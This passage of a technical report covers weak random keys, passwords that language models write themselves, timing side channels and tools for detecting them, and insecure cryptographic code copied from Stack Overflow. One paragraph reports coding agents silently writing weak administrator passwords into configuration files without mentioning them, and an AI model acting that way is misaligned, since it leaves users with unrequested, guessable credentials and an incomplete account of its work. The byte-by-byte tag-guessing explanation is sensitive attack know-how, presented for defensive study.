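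Heninger, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman showed in 2012 that the problem extended well beyond Debian. They collected public keys from TLS and SSH servers across the internet and compared them. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and nobody can feasibly recover the primes from one well-made product. But if two keys share one prime, comparing them can reveal all the primes. Using small numbers for illustration, one key might contain 7 × 11 = 77 and the other 7 × 13 = 91. The greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, and dividing by it gives the other prime in each key. A computer can find such a divisor almost instantly, even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

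In this way they obtained the private keys of 0.5% of the TLS servers, and the DSA keys of about 1% of the SSH servers, which had used poor random numbers in their signatures. Most of the vulnerable machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices, some of which generated their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered enough unpredictable data. The faults affected many manufacturers' products and did not all begin at the same time. A manufacturer or owner who tested one device would have found a working key and missed the fault, because the matching prime was in someone else's device.

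### Passwords that a language model writes itself

When a program needs a password, a language model can write code that calls a secure generator, or it can write out the password itself, piece by piece. If it writes the password itself, it chooses each piece according to probability, usually favouring the likelier ones. Because the model is trained to produce typical text, it tends to produce typical-looking passwords, which are easier to guess.

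For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the AI security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. The company got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. No password contained the same character twice. About five in six truly random 16-character passwords would contain a repeat, even though people tend to think repeats look less random.

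Irregular estimated an entropy of about 27 bits from the frequency of each character at each position, compared with 98 for a random password of that length. That estimate is probably too high, because adding up the positions ignores how strongly each character depends on the ones before it. Eastlake and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, min-entropy, which is about 1.5 bits for a password that turns up 18 times in 50. Someone who guessed that password first would have been right in over a third of the conversations.

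Irregular used some of GPT-5.2's own probabilities to estimate that a single 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, when it should have had over 120. GitGuardian's *the bot fingerprint detecting llm passwords* examined 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were distinct. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, so a test for duplicates would have passed them, but 52% of GPT-5.2's passwords contained the pair "7!". One of Meta's Llama models put the same six characters into 96% of its passwords.

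Password-strength meters don't detect this. Irregular put one of Claude's passwords into several, including the one in the password manager KeePass, and they rated it at about 100 bits. These meters check a single password by counting the kinds of character and searching for dictionary words, with no information about what the same model wrote for other people. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more varied, didn't help much. At Claude's highest temperature, the most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

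Research on random numbers more generally has found similar results, with some exceptions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 statistical distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed on every distribution. *FLIPS* (2026) uses such biases to tell models apart, by applying NIST's test suite to sequences they have written. However, most of the models in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) produced four-digit PINs that were close to evenly spread. The bias therefore varies with the model and the format, and a good result for PINs doesn't mean that passwords will be random too.

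Models generate better random numbers when they use tools. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can produce fairly good ones by running a generator, or even by working through its arithmetic step by step. But they still need an unpredictable seed. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an adversary who knows enough about the prompt can predict a seed the model wrote itself. A sound algorithm with such a seed has the same weakness as the hashed counter.

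Coding agents can run a secure generator with one command, but Irregular found that they don't always do so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6, usually ran one when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular gives examples but no rates, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. In the more troubling examples, nobody mentioned a password. Some agents that set up a database wrote its administrator password into a configuration file, where the owner might never look. The database then started normally and accepted the password.

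GitGuardian also estimated how common such passwords are. It built statistical models of the passwords each AI model tends to generate and applied them to 34 million passwords exposed on GitHub, the code-sharing site, between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed about 28,000 as model-written, fewer than one in a thousand, and concluded that the problem was not widespread. GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed passwords, so that conclusion runs against its commercial interest. However, its criteria were deliberately strict and would have missed some model-written passwords. Some of the passwords it found were in files that set up new servers, and AI agents had committed some of the files themselves.

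## Why do tests miss secrets leaked through running time?

A key from a secure generator can still leak while a program uses it. If a step takes longer for some secret values than for others, anyone who can time the program learns something about the secret. The standard example is the last step in checking a message authentication code. The recipient's program computes the correct 16-byte tag and compares it with the tag that arrived with the message. The obvious way to write the comparison is to go through the bytes in order and stop at the first mismatch:

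```
for i from 1 to 16:
    if received[i] differs from correct[i]: reject
accept
```

This function accepts the correct tag and rejects every other one, so it passes even the negative tests that expose a missing check. But it needs only one comparison to reject a tag whose first byte is wrong, and at least six to reject a wrong tag whose first five bytes are right.

An attacker who wants a valid tag for a forged message can use this difference to guess the tag one byte at a time. The attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest to reject, and moves on to the second. This requires at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while guessing the whole tag at once could require up to 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The time differences are tiny, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out the noise, but even a million repetitions of each guess would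 leave the total far below 10³⁸.

A safe comparison checks all 16 bytes, whatever it finds, before returning a result. Python's standard library includes one, `hmac.compare_digest`. A program that calls it accepts and rejects exactly the same tags as one that uses `==`.

Running time can also reveal keys, as Kocher (1996) showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. RSA and several related schemes raise numbers to a secret power. A simple program works through the binary digits of that power and does an extra multiplication for every 1. Njungle, Kayang and colleagues (2026), in *DALC-CT*, give the example of the powers 140 and 240, which are 10001100 and 11110000 in binary. The first needs three extra multiplications and the second needs four. Kocher found that an attacker who carefully times such operations may be able to recover the whole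 key, using little computation and often knowing only the encrypted messages.

### The rules for constant-time code

Constant-time code is code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret values. To write it, programmers follow three rules:

- Never use a secret to decide which instructions run next. The comparison that stops early breaks this rule.
- Never use a secret to decide which place in memory to read or write.
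- Never give a secret to an instruction that takes longer for some numbers than for others, as division does on many processors.

The second rule is needed because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If a program reads a table at a position that depends on the key, an attacker running another program on the same machine may be able to work out which part of the table the first program read.

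Several implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, broke the third rule by dividing a number that depended on the secret key. NIST has since standardized Kyber as ML-KEM. *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada, 2024) reports that an attacker could have used the timing of these divisions, a flaw called KyberSlash, to recover the private key.

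Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, call "constant-time" a misnomer because the usual rules for such code restrict its branches and memory accesses, not its running time. They also describe an effect that the rules don't cover. Processors slow down to avoid overheating, and their heat depends slightly on the numbers they handle, so code that follows all the rules can still run at a speed that varies with a secret.

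### Why a single run cannot show the leak

Suppose two copies of a program use four-byte tags and hold different keys, so the correct tag differs between them. Both copies receive the same wrong tag.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Tag received | 7A 10 C4 2E | 7A 10 C4 2E |
| Correct tag (secret) | 7A 10 C4 9F | 31 88 05 D2 |
| Answer | Reject | Reject |
| Bytes compared if the program stops early | 4 | 1 |
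| Bytes compared by a safe program | 4 | 4 |

The duration of a single run is always consistent with a program being constant-time, because a constant-time program could take that long on every input. The fault in the early-stopping program therefore appears only when someone compares the durations of its two runs.

Write T(p, s) for the running time with public input p and secret s. Constant-time code has to satisfy

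T(p, s₁) = T(p, s₂), for every p and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂

A functional requirement, such as "reject this tag", classifies each run as good or bad, and a program meets it if all its runs are good. The timing equation can't be written that way, because it relates one run to another. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements on a program's whole set of runs *hyperproperties*.

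A test suite runs the code many times, but each test only compares one run's output with an expected output. Many suites also use the same key in every test, so no two runs differ only in the secret. Even if a programmer timed every test, there would be no correct duration to compare the times with.

### Measuring running times

The most direct check is to time many runs and compare them statistically. Dudect, a 2016 tool, runs a function on two classes of input, such as keys with a 0 in a certain position and keys with a 1 there, and counts the processor cycles each run takes. It then applies Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the scatter in the data would explain.

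Tests for timing leaks can report leaks that don't exist and miss ones that do. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *SILENT*, simulated measurements so that they knew whether a leak was present. When each measurement resembled the one before, as can happen on real machines because of caches, most existing tools raised far too many false alarms. Only dudect avoided this, but its threshold was so cautious that it missed leaks the others detected.

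Their own tool, SILENT, allows for this dependence and lets the user decide how small a leak is negligible. It looks for evidence against the statement

|qₖ(X) − qₖ(Y)| ≤ Δ, for every k tested

Here X and Y are the running times for the two classes, and qₖ is the time below which k percent of a class's running times fall. Δ is the largest difference the user is willing to ignore. With enough measurements, SILENT's false alarm rate stays at or below a limit the user sets.

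The researchers tried the test on KyberSlash, a real leak of about 20 processor cycles. They estimated how many measurements they would need for a 90% chance of detection, using different guesses about the leak's size. Then they ran the test on 1,000 sets of that many measurements, with the false alarm rate set to 10%.

| Guessed size of leak (cycles) | Difference ignored, Δ (cycles) | Measurements per set | Sets in which SILENT reported the leak |
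|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 1,826 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 785 | 69% |
| 25 | 5 | 441 | 44% |
| 50 | 40 | 1,738 | 11% |

With 441 measurements, code with a known flaw passed more often than it failed. With Δ set to 40 cycles, it nearly always passed, as it should, because the user had declared a leak of that size harmless. A pass therefore means the tester found no convincing evidence of a difference larger than Δ between these two classes of input, on this machine, with this many measurements. SILENT's guarantee limits false alarms, but it limits missed leaks only if the tester has collected enough data.

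Experts disagree about the right value of Δ. Dunsche and colleagues cite one group that considered differences below 100 nanoseconds unexploitable, a standard that KyberSlash would pass. They also cite a researcher who argues that an attacker on a local network can detect a difference of a single clock cycle.

Ordinary websites can have leaks much larger than 20 cycles. Dunsche and colleagues built a login server that looks up the username first and hashes the password only if the user exists, so it replies more slowly to real usernames. SILENT detected the difference with 1,500 measurements on the same machine and about 7,000 over the internet. For a server on another continent, noise raised the estimated number of measurements needed to nearly 400,000.

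### Following the instructions

Counting the instructions a program executes avoids the noise in timing measurements. DALC-CT, a tool by Njungle and colleagues, runs a compiled program with different secrets, sorts the executed instructions into 13 classes and compares the totals. In one example, the correct password was "secret". A checker that stopped at the first wrong letter executed 242 load instructions, which read from memory, when given the correct password, and 153 when given "secure", which differs at the fourth letter. A constant-time checker executed 259 load instructions in both cases.

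DALC-CT gave the right verdict on all 22 programs that Njungle and colleagues tried, and it needed at most five runs to expose a leak. But these were well-known examples, and the two described in detail are only a few lines long. A pass means that the instruction totals matched for the secrets tried, so a branch that only a rare secret triggers could go undetected. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not account for caches. A table lookup executes the same instructions whichever entry it reads, so the totals match even if the entry's position is secret and the cache makes the running time vary.

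TIMECOP, another tool, can work from a single run because it follows the secret key through the program's instructions instead of comparing running times. It marks the key as memory that the program has never filled in. Valgrind, the memory checker whose warnings led to Debian's broken generator, then reports every branch and memory address that depends on the key. Some of these reports are harmless. For example, a program might set the last bit of a secret number to 1 and then check whether the result is zero. The answer is always no, so the check reveals nothing, but TIMECOP still reports it. A pass covers only the instructions that the run reached.

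### Proving that code is constant-time

A proof can cover every possible secret. BINSEC/REL2 replaces secret values with symbols and searches for two secrets that would make the program behave differently. If it finds such a pair, it reports the pair as evidence. If the search finishes without finding one, the program is constant-time up to a certain number of instructions.

Complete proofs exist for some widely used code. Amazon Web Services (2026) presented machine-checked proofs that hand-written assembly code gives correct results, uses memory safely and is constant-time. There are 36 for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, NIST's new signature standard. The company's slides also list 191 and 193 proofs, respectively, for the C code, but those cover memory and type safety, not timing.

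A pass of this kind is the strongest available because it means the code follows the rules for all inputs. It still depends on the rules being complete, so a proof about branches, memory addresses and slow instructions does not rule out a leak through the processor's temperature. Attempts at proof can be useful even when they fail. Bhargavan and colleagues report that their verified version of Kyber helped uncover KyberSlash in other versions.

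### Leaks in candidates for a signature standard

NIST is choosing more signature schemes that quantum computers should not be able to break, and it expects candidates to resist timing attacks. Adjonyo and colleagues checked 302 variants of 15 schemes with TIMECOP, BINSEC/REL2, dudect and a second statistical tool, but didn't run every tool on every variant. After removing false alarms by hand, they reported 26 issues to the developers.

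| Developers' response | Issues |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 |
| Acknowledged but not fixed | 10 |
| Judged not exploitable | 9 |
| No answer | 2 |

Specialists had written this code for a competition in which timing mattered, so the five repairs are fairly strong evidence that skill and good intentions are not enough to prevent timing leaks. In all five cases the program accessed memory at a position that depended on a secret, and counting instructions would probably not reveal this. One case was in the copy of AES included with the scheme Preon, where the AES code looked up bytes in a table. Adjonyo and colleagues didn't try to recover a key from any of the schemes, so their results don't show how many of the leaks an attacker could have used.

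Many of the harmless violations came from programs that draw random values and discard those outside a certain range. The running time varies with the number of draws, but an attacker learns only about values that the program never uses. Several developers gave similar reasons for not fixing issues they had acknowledged.

TIMECOP raised 10,247 alerts, while BINSEC/REL2 raised 598. In the samples the researchers examined, 67% of TIMECOP's alerts were false and none of BINSEC/REL2's were. But BINSEC/REL2 ran out of time or memory before it reached the end of the programs, and TIMECOP found real violations in the parts BINSEC/REL2 never reached.

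dudect raised no alert on LESS or Mirath, two schemes whose developers later fixed leaks that the other tools had found. The researchers had compared keys that differed in one of three bits, chosen without regard to how each scheme works. A clean result for three bits says little about the rest of the key, and a developer who ran only dudect in this way would have been wrongly reassured.

### What compilers change

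A compiler must preserve a program's results but need not preserve its running time. A careful programmer who needs one secret entry of a table will have the program read every entry and select the right one by arithmetic. The compiler may turn that arithmetic into a branch that behaves differently at the right entry. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) explains that the processor then takes a different time for that entry, and that an attacker with enough measurements can exploit a difference of a few cycles. The company has added functions to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, that let programmers mark such a selection so the compiler keeps it constant-time.

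In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) collected leaks compilers had introduced to learn which optimizations cause them and how programmers can switch those off. KyberSlash also depended on the compiler. Dunsche and colleagues note that the leaking division appeared when Kyber's reference code was compiled for small size on certain platforms.

Compilers can undo a programmer's precautions, but the constant-time password checker in the DALC-CT study stayed constant-time with two compilers at three levels of optimization. The leaky version's leak varied widely with the compiler. At the same level of optimization, the load instruction counts for the two passwords differed by 4 with one compiler and by 84 with the other. Reading the source would not have revealed this variation, which is why Adjonyo and colleagues examined compiled programs.

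### How many developers use the tools

Jancar and colleagues surveyed developers of cryptographic libraries in 2022. *ZeroLeak* (2023), a paper on repairing such leaks with language models, cites their finding that 61.4% either didn't know about tools for checking constant-time code or didn't use them. Many blamed poor usability or lack of maintenance, according to Dunsche and colleagues, and some distrusted statistical tools because of false alarms. These developers write cryptography for others to use, so the share among ordinary programmers is probably higher.

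Little seems to have changed since. In *CT-LLVM*, Zhang and Barthe count dozens of tools that check code for timing leaks but still describe them as seldom used. In February 2025, a public call invited the teams in NIST's signature competition to submit their code to a collection that TIMECOP's developers check. Only one team had done so when Adjonyo and colleagues wrote their paper, although 14 candidates remained in the competition.

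Developers also differ about which attackers they have to stop. OpenSSL's policy excludes timing attacks that work only from the same machine. Google's BoringSSL has a stricter policy, yet *SoK* (Brumley, 2026) found that a single observation of BoringSSL gave a signal several orders of magnitude stronger than a single observation of OpenSSL.

### Timing leaks in code from language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether the running time of model-written code depends on secrets. The closest is CIPHER, in which Manolov and colleagues had a language model read generated Python programs and label their faults. One label covers programs that compare tags or other secrets with an ordinary == sign. Reading the code is a reasonable way to find that mistake, which is visible in a single line. But Manolov and colleagues state that their method does not capture faults that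 require side-channel measurement, which means measuring running time and similar physical traces. The method therefore can't show how large a leak is or whether an attacker could use it.

Benchmarks that run the generated code can also miss these leaks. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measures time, but only to check whether a program finishes within a limit. This catches code that an attacker could tie up with a slow input, but a program that leaks a tag through differences of a few nanoseconds would finish well within the limit.

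Developers can run the timing tools on model-written code, and at least one has. *Krypteia 0.1*, the announcement of a cryptographic library written partly with AI, reports checks of the most heavily used parts of the code with dudect and ctgrind, a tool that works like TIMECOP. The developer describes the library as unaudited. The checks ran on an ordinary computer, but part of the library is meant for small embedded devices, where the same instructions may take different amounts of time.

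## What did studies of Stack Overflow and human-written cryptographic code find?

Programmers were releasing software with these faults long before language models wrote code. In the early 2010s researchers began to count the faults in Android apps, and then to ask where the code had come from. They suspected Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. The site tells readers to vote for answers they find useful, and the quickest way to check whether code is useful is to run it.

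### Six rules and 11,748 apps

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, built a tool called CryptoLint that checks finished apps by static analysis. It finds the places where an app calls Java's cryptographic library and traces the key, the salt and other inputs back to their origin. One of those inputs is the *initialization vector*, or IV, a starting value that CBC mode mixes into the first block of a message. The tool checks six rules:

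| Rule | What an app loses by breaking it |
|---|---|
| Do not encrypt in ECB mode | Equal blocks of a message remain recognisable |
| Do not use CBC mode with an IV that isn't random | Equal messages under one key remain recognisable |
| Do not use a constant encryption key | Anyone with a copy of the app can find the key |
| Do not use a constant salt with passwords | A thief can prepare guesses in advance |
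| Do not use fewer than 1,000 iterations with passwords | Each guess costs the thief very little |
| Do not start the secure random generator from a constant | Every copy of the app produces the same "random" values |

Of the 11,748 apps that used the library, 10,327 broke at least one rule, which is 88%.

The first two rules follow from a definition of secrecy framed as a game. An attacker picks two messages of equal length, an opponent who holds the key encrypts one of them, and the attacker has to say which. They may play many rounds. An encryption scheme is secure in this sense if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than guessing. An attacker can beat ECB in the first round by picking one message with two identical blocks and another with two different blocks, then checking whether the two encrypted blocks match.

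An attacker also wins the game against any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same output, such as CBC with a constant IV, because the attacker can learn what one message looks like encrypted and recognise it later.

A programmer could use ECB without choosing it. Java lets the caller specify a cipher, a mode and a padding method, but requires only the cipher, and both Java and Android defaulted to ECB when no mode was given. A programmer who specified only "AES" therefore got a good cipher in its weakest mode. Egele and colleagues also found that the documentation for CBC did not mention that the IV must not be constant.

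The 88% is the share of apps with at least one violation anywhere in their code, so it includes an app that calls the library correctly fifty times and wrongly once. It also includes apps whose only violations are in a third-party library, and a popular library can put the same mistake into thousands of apps. *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov, 2018) addresses this problem with a tool that traces each misuse to the code responsible for it.

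Misuse rates do not measure how serious the violations are. A constant key used to encrypt a game's high scores breaks the same rule as one used to protect bank details. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) reported that studies of Android apps had found misuse rates of 87% to 96%, and objected that those studies had not examined whether the findings were valid or how severe they were.

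But none of the six rules requires a MAC, so an app that encrypts in CBC mode with a random key and a random IV passes them all even if it doesn't use one. The 88% figure probably overstates the share of apps that an attacker could profitably break, though it also leaves out apps whose only flaw is one that CryptoLint didn't check for.

### Why programmers misuse sound libraries

Faulty libraries explain only a small part of the problem. In 2014, Lazar and colleagues examined cryptographic flaws in the CVE database, the public register of vulnerabilities, and traced 83% to misuse of an API, according to *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019). Mistakes in the libraries themselves account for at most 17%. However, the register contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, and it lists each flaw once however many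 programs it affects, so Java's acceptance of blank signatures would be a single entry.

Nadi and colleagues surveyed 48 developers for a 2016 study of why Java programmers struggle with cryptographic APIs, and found that the developers had difficulty using the algorithms correctly. Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason. Chen and colleagues also cite interviews by Xie and colleagues with 15 developers, most of whom knew a reasonable amount about security but did not think ensuring it was their job.

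Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) surveyed 295 people who had published Android apps. At least three quarters of those who had dealt with encrypted connections, encryption of stored data or app permissions had looked the topic up. For the two encryption topics, most had done so much as they would for any other programming problem, usually with a search engine or Stack Overflow.

### An experiment with four sources of advice

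Acar's team then tested whether the source of advice matters. *You Get Where You're Looking for* first reported the experiment in 2016, and the researchers summarized it in the 2017 article. They gave 54 people with some Android experience an unfinished app that tracked its user's location, and asked them to complete four tasks in 20 to 30 minutes each. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, another only two books, and the last could use anything.

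The instructions did not mention security, but every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. The researchers checked beforehand that each source contained a secure answer to every task. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose certificate carried the wrong name. Participants could write a check for that certificate or tell the app to accept all certificates. The other tasks were to store a login name and password on the phone, let other apps by the same developer use a service, and make a button dial a phone number. Only the certificate task was close to cryptography, so the experiment is better evidence about Android security in general than about cryptographic libraries.

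They scored each solution for function first, and then scored the working ones for security.

| Source | Tasks with a working solution | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51% (18 of 35) |
| Books | 66% | 73% (27 of 37) |
| Official documentation | 40% | 86% (18 of 21) |

Stack Overflow and the official documentation ranked in opposite order on the two scores, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants with a free choice produced working solutions that were secure 66% of the time, which was not significantly different from the Stack Overflow result. Most people in this group read more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached.

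These numbers are small, and 89% of the participants were students. The security score covers only finished tasks, so the groups' scores may differ partly because they finished different tasks. The 14 professionals completed slightly more tasks than the other participants, a median of three against two, but their working solutions were no more secure. The median participant wrote 67% of their working solutions securely, among both the professionals and the rest.

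Participants had been asked to think aloud, and in 79% of the tasks they never mentioned security. Some noticed the problem but used the code anyway, including one who said, "I know this is a very bad idea".

The researchers also read the Stack Overflow discussions that participants had visited. Of the 41 that were relevant to the tasks, 20 contained working code. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten explained the danger. Discussions with code averaged 98 votes, compared with four for those without. Discussions with secure code seemed to have more votes than those with insecure code, but there were too few discussions to be sure.

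### Stack Overflow's code in 1.3 million apps

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) searched apps from Google's store to see how much of this code reaches the public, which an experiment cannot show. The researchers collected every piece of code, or *snippet*, that used a security library in Stack Overflow's Android discussions, and had 3,834 after removing duplicates.

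Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if the fault was plain, such as a constant key or a disabled certificate check. If a snippet's safety depended on something the user would supply, they called it secure. They then trained a classifier, a program that learned from these labels which words and symbols tend to occur in insecure code, and applied it to the full set. They found 1,161 insecure snippets, or 30% of the set.

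Apps are usually available only in compiled form, so the researchers translated both apps and snippets into a common format. They compared the code one *method* (Java's name for a function) at a time. To match a snippet, an app's method had to move data in a way that was at least 91% similar and contain all the snippet's constants and calls to security libraries. They searched 1,305,820 free apps.

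| Apps containing | Number | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Any matching security-related snippet | 200,672 | 15.4% |
| At least one insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| The most common insecure snippet | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |

The paper's best-known figure, 97.9%, is the second row divided by the first. It is the share of apps matching a security-related snippet that matched at least one insecure snippet. Among all apps, 15% had an insecure match, and 30% of the code on Stack Overflow was insecure. The 97.9% figure also doesn't measure the chance that a developer who copies a snippet gets an insecure one, because it counts apps with several secure matches and only one insecure match.

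A single snippet accounts for most of the insecure matches. In Java, a component called a TrustManager decides whether to accept a server's certificate. The snippet replaces it with one whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate. The other matches were much more mixed. For secret-key encryption, 21,239 apps had an insecure match and 19,452 a secure one. For hash functions, 4,012 apps had a secure match and only 14 an insecure one.

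The empty TrustManager is also the weakest evidence of copying. An empty method has no constants, calls or data flow to compare, so the researchers matched these by their method names, which Java prescribes. Two programmers who had never visited Stack Overflow could easily write the same code to get rid of a certificate error. The count is good evidence that a great many apps contained this fault, but much weaker evidence of where their developers got it.

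Of the 200,672 apps, 198,347 matched a snippet from a question and 40,786 matched one from an answer. People who ask for help often paste in code they have already written, so some of the matching code may have been in an app before it was posted on Stack Overflow.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that the code in the apps and on Stack Overflow might have come from a third source. They thought this unlikely because Stack Overflow was the most popular site of its kind, Acar's team had found that developers relied on it, and insecure snippets with more views appeared in more apps. The last argument is the least convincing, since many developers who made a common mistake would visit a page about it even if none of them copied anything.

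Errors by the classifier matter less. A later paper by the lead author's team reported that the classifier was 86% accurate. About 85% of the snippets it flagged as insecure were insecure, and it found about 75% of the insecure ones. If those rates hold for the snippets not labelled by hand, the true share of insecure code was closer to a third than to 30%. The number of affected apps would change little, because nobody disputes that the empty TrustManager is insecure.

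People also edit answers on Stack Overflow, sometimes to fix a security flaw, but the fix doesn't reach programs that already contain the old version. Jallow and colleagues studied such revisions in 2024 and found outdated snippets in open-source projects. A researcher who compares an app with the website's current text may therefore miss a copied flaw, or may find an answer that looks safe now but was unsafe when people copied it.

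### Votes, acceptance and reputation

Chen and colleagues tested whether the Stack Overflow community had identified the secure code among Java answers posted between 2008 and 2017. They used a program to find security-related code that appeared in similar form at least twice, then labelled it secure or insecure by hand. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure. Among answers about encrypted connections, 70% were insecure.

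| | Secure answers | Insecure answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from votes | 5 | 14 | Not significant |
| Average views of the discussion | 18,713 | 36,580 | Significant, but negligible in size |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 | Significant, but negligible in size |
| Share that the asker accepted | 38% | 37% | None to speak of |

It is safer to conclude from the first row that votes did not separate secure answers from insecure ones than that readers preferred insecure code. The averages seem to show such a preference, and people have often repeated the finding in that form, but a few very popular answers can produce averages like these. The statistical test, which compares the rank order of the answers, gave a p-value of 0.97, nowhere near a detectable difference.

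Answers from users with high reputations were somewhat less likely to be insecure. Stack Overflow gives users points when others vote for their posts, and calls those with at least 20,000 points "trusted users". Of 208 answers by trusted users, 34% were insecure, compared with 45% of all answers. One contributor with 27,700 points gave nearly identical code in reply to two questions, using ECB mode in one and a mode called CFB in the other because those were the modes the askers had requested, and did not mention that ECB is unsafe.

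The empty TrustManager shows how an insecure answer earns approval. People ask about a certificate error, and the snippet makes the error message disappear. Chen and colleagues found 32 answers with nearly the same code of this kind, and the askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, six others had a comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning.

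Insecure code spread even when readers had left warnings about it. In the 2017 study of apps, insecure answers with a warning had an average score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without, and snippets with warnings appeared in more apps. This is probably because a popular page has more visitors who copy the code and more who object to it.

The 45% depends on what the researchers counted as secure. They counted the CFB answer as secure, though CFB on its own has no MAC. Requiring authenticated encryption would have raised the share of insecure answers. They also counted some answers from 2008 and 2009 as insecure for using TLS 1.0, but no one published practical attacks on it until years later, so the people who wrote and upvoted those answers could hardly have known it was insecure.

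### Search results and warnings that offer an alternative

Most developers reach Stack Overflow through a search engine. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) asked 192 developers to search for help with the cipher, key and IV of an encryption program. They labelled each Stack Overflow page in the results by the security of its top answer. One of the top three results led to insecure code 22.8% of the time, and to secure code 9.2% of the time. The top three results received 79% of all clicks.

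The supply of pages explains only part of that gap. Stack Overflow had 2,057 insecure pages relevant to the three tasks and 1,671 secure ones, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, while the ratio of the two chances is about 2.5 to 1. The researchers also scored how closely Google's order matched two ideal orders, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.89 against a ranking by votes and 0.45 against a ranking by security.

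They then built a version of the search engine that ranked secure pages higher and insecure pages lower, and had 218 developers write three small programs using either the new version or the original. The new version reduced the insecure share of the Stack Overflow results that participants saw from 69% to 17%. Being given the new version made no significant difference by itself to the security of their programs. Within that group, though, people who searched more averaged about 1.9 secure programs out of three, compared with 1.6 for those who searched less. With the original engine, the average stayed near 1.6 however much people searched.

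That pattern is what one would expect if the better results helped those who used them. But participants chose how much to search, and only 218 of the 827 who began the study finished it, so the pattern is not enough to show that re-ranking makes the average developer's code safer.

In an earlier study, *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to recognise insecure cryptographic code and find similar code that was secure. For 99.37% of the insecure examples, Stack Overflow already had a secure one that served the same purpose. They modified the site to show a warning beside insecure code, with links to the secure alternatives, and a reminder when somebody copied the insecure version anyway. The modified site also ranked posts containing only secure code higher in its search results.

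In a trial with two common encryption tasks, people who used the modified site wrote significantly more secure code than a control group, and their code worked equally well. Comments warning that the empty TrustManager was dangerous had not stopped people from copying it, but those comments often left readers with a certificate error and no other way to fix it. The modified site gave them alternative code to paste. Because the site combined several changes, the trial can't show how much the warning alone contributed.

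### Scoring function and security separately

In these studies, votes, acceptance, search rank and frequent copying were associated with the usefulness of code, which readers could judge by running it, but were little or no guide to its security. These signals are attractive as measures of code quality because they are freely available for millions of examples. Security had to be assessed separately, by checking the code against rules, having experts read it or attacking it.

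Later researchers have combined the two kinds of result in different ways. The *misuse rate* is the share of working programs in which a study detects at least one misuse. The *joint pass rate* is the share of all tasks on which the code passes both the functional and the security tests. The experiment by Acar and colleagues came before most of this work and covered more than cryptography, but their percentages yield a similar pair of figures:

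| Source | Working solutions that were insecure | Tasks with a working and secure solution |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 49% | 34% |
| Books | 27% | 48% |
| Official documentation | 14% | 34% |

By the second measure, Stack Overflow and the official documentation were equally good, but participants failed in different ways. Those using the official documentation mostly failed by not producing a working solution, which they could discover by running the app. The Stack Overflow group produced 17 insecure solutions, all of which worked.

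## How often do language models misuse cryptographic APIs?

Studies have reported cryptographic faults in anywhere from under 1% to 97% of the model-written code samples they examined. Most of that variation comes from what each study asked the models to write and what it counted as a fault, although newer models make some mistakes less often than older ones. The models learned to program largely from public code, which includes plenty of the faulty cryptography that researchers had already found in apps and on Stack Overflow.

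### Forty-eight Java tasks for GPT-4

In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, then the newest model in ChatGPT, on 48 programming tasks that each required a security library. One task asked for a Java program "to derive cryptographic keys from a user's password". The tasks contained no hints about security, and the researchers made them complex enough to leave room for mistakes.

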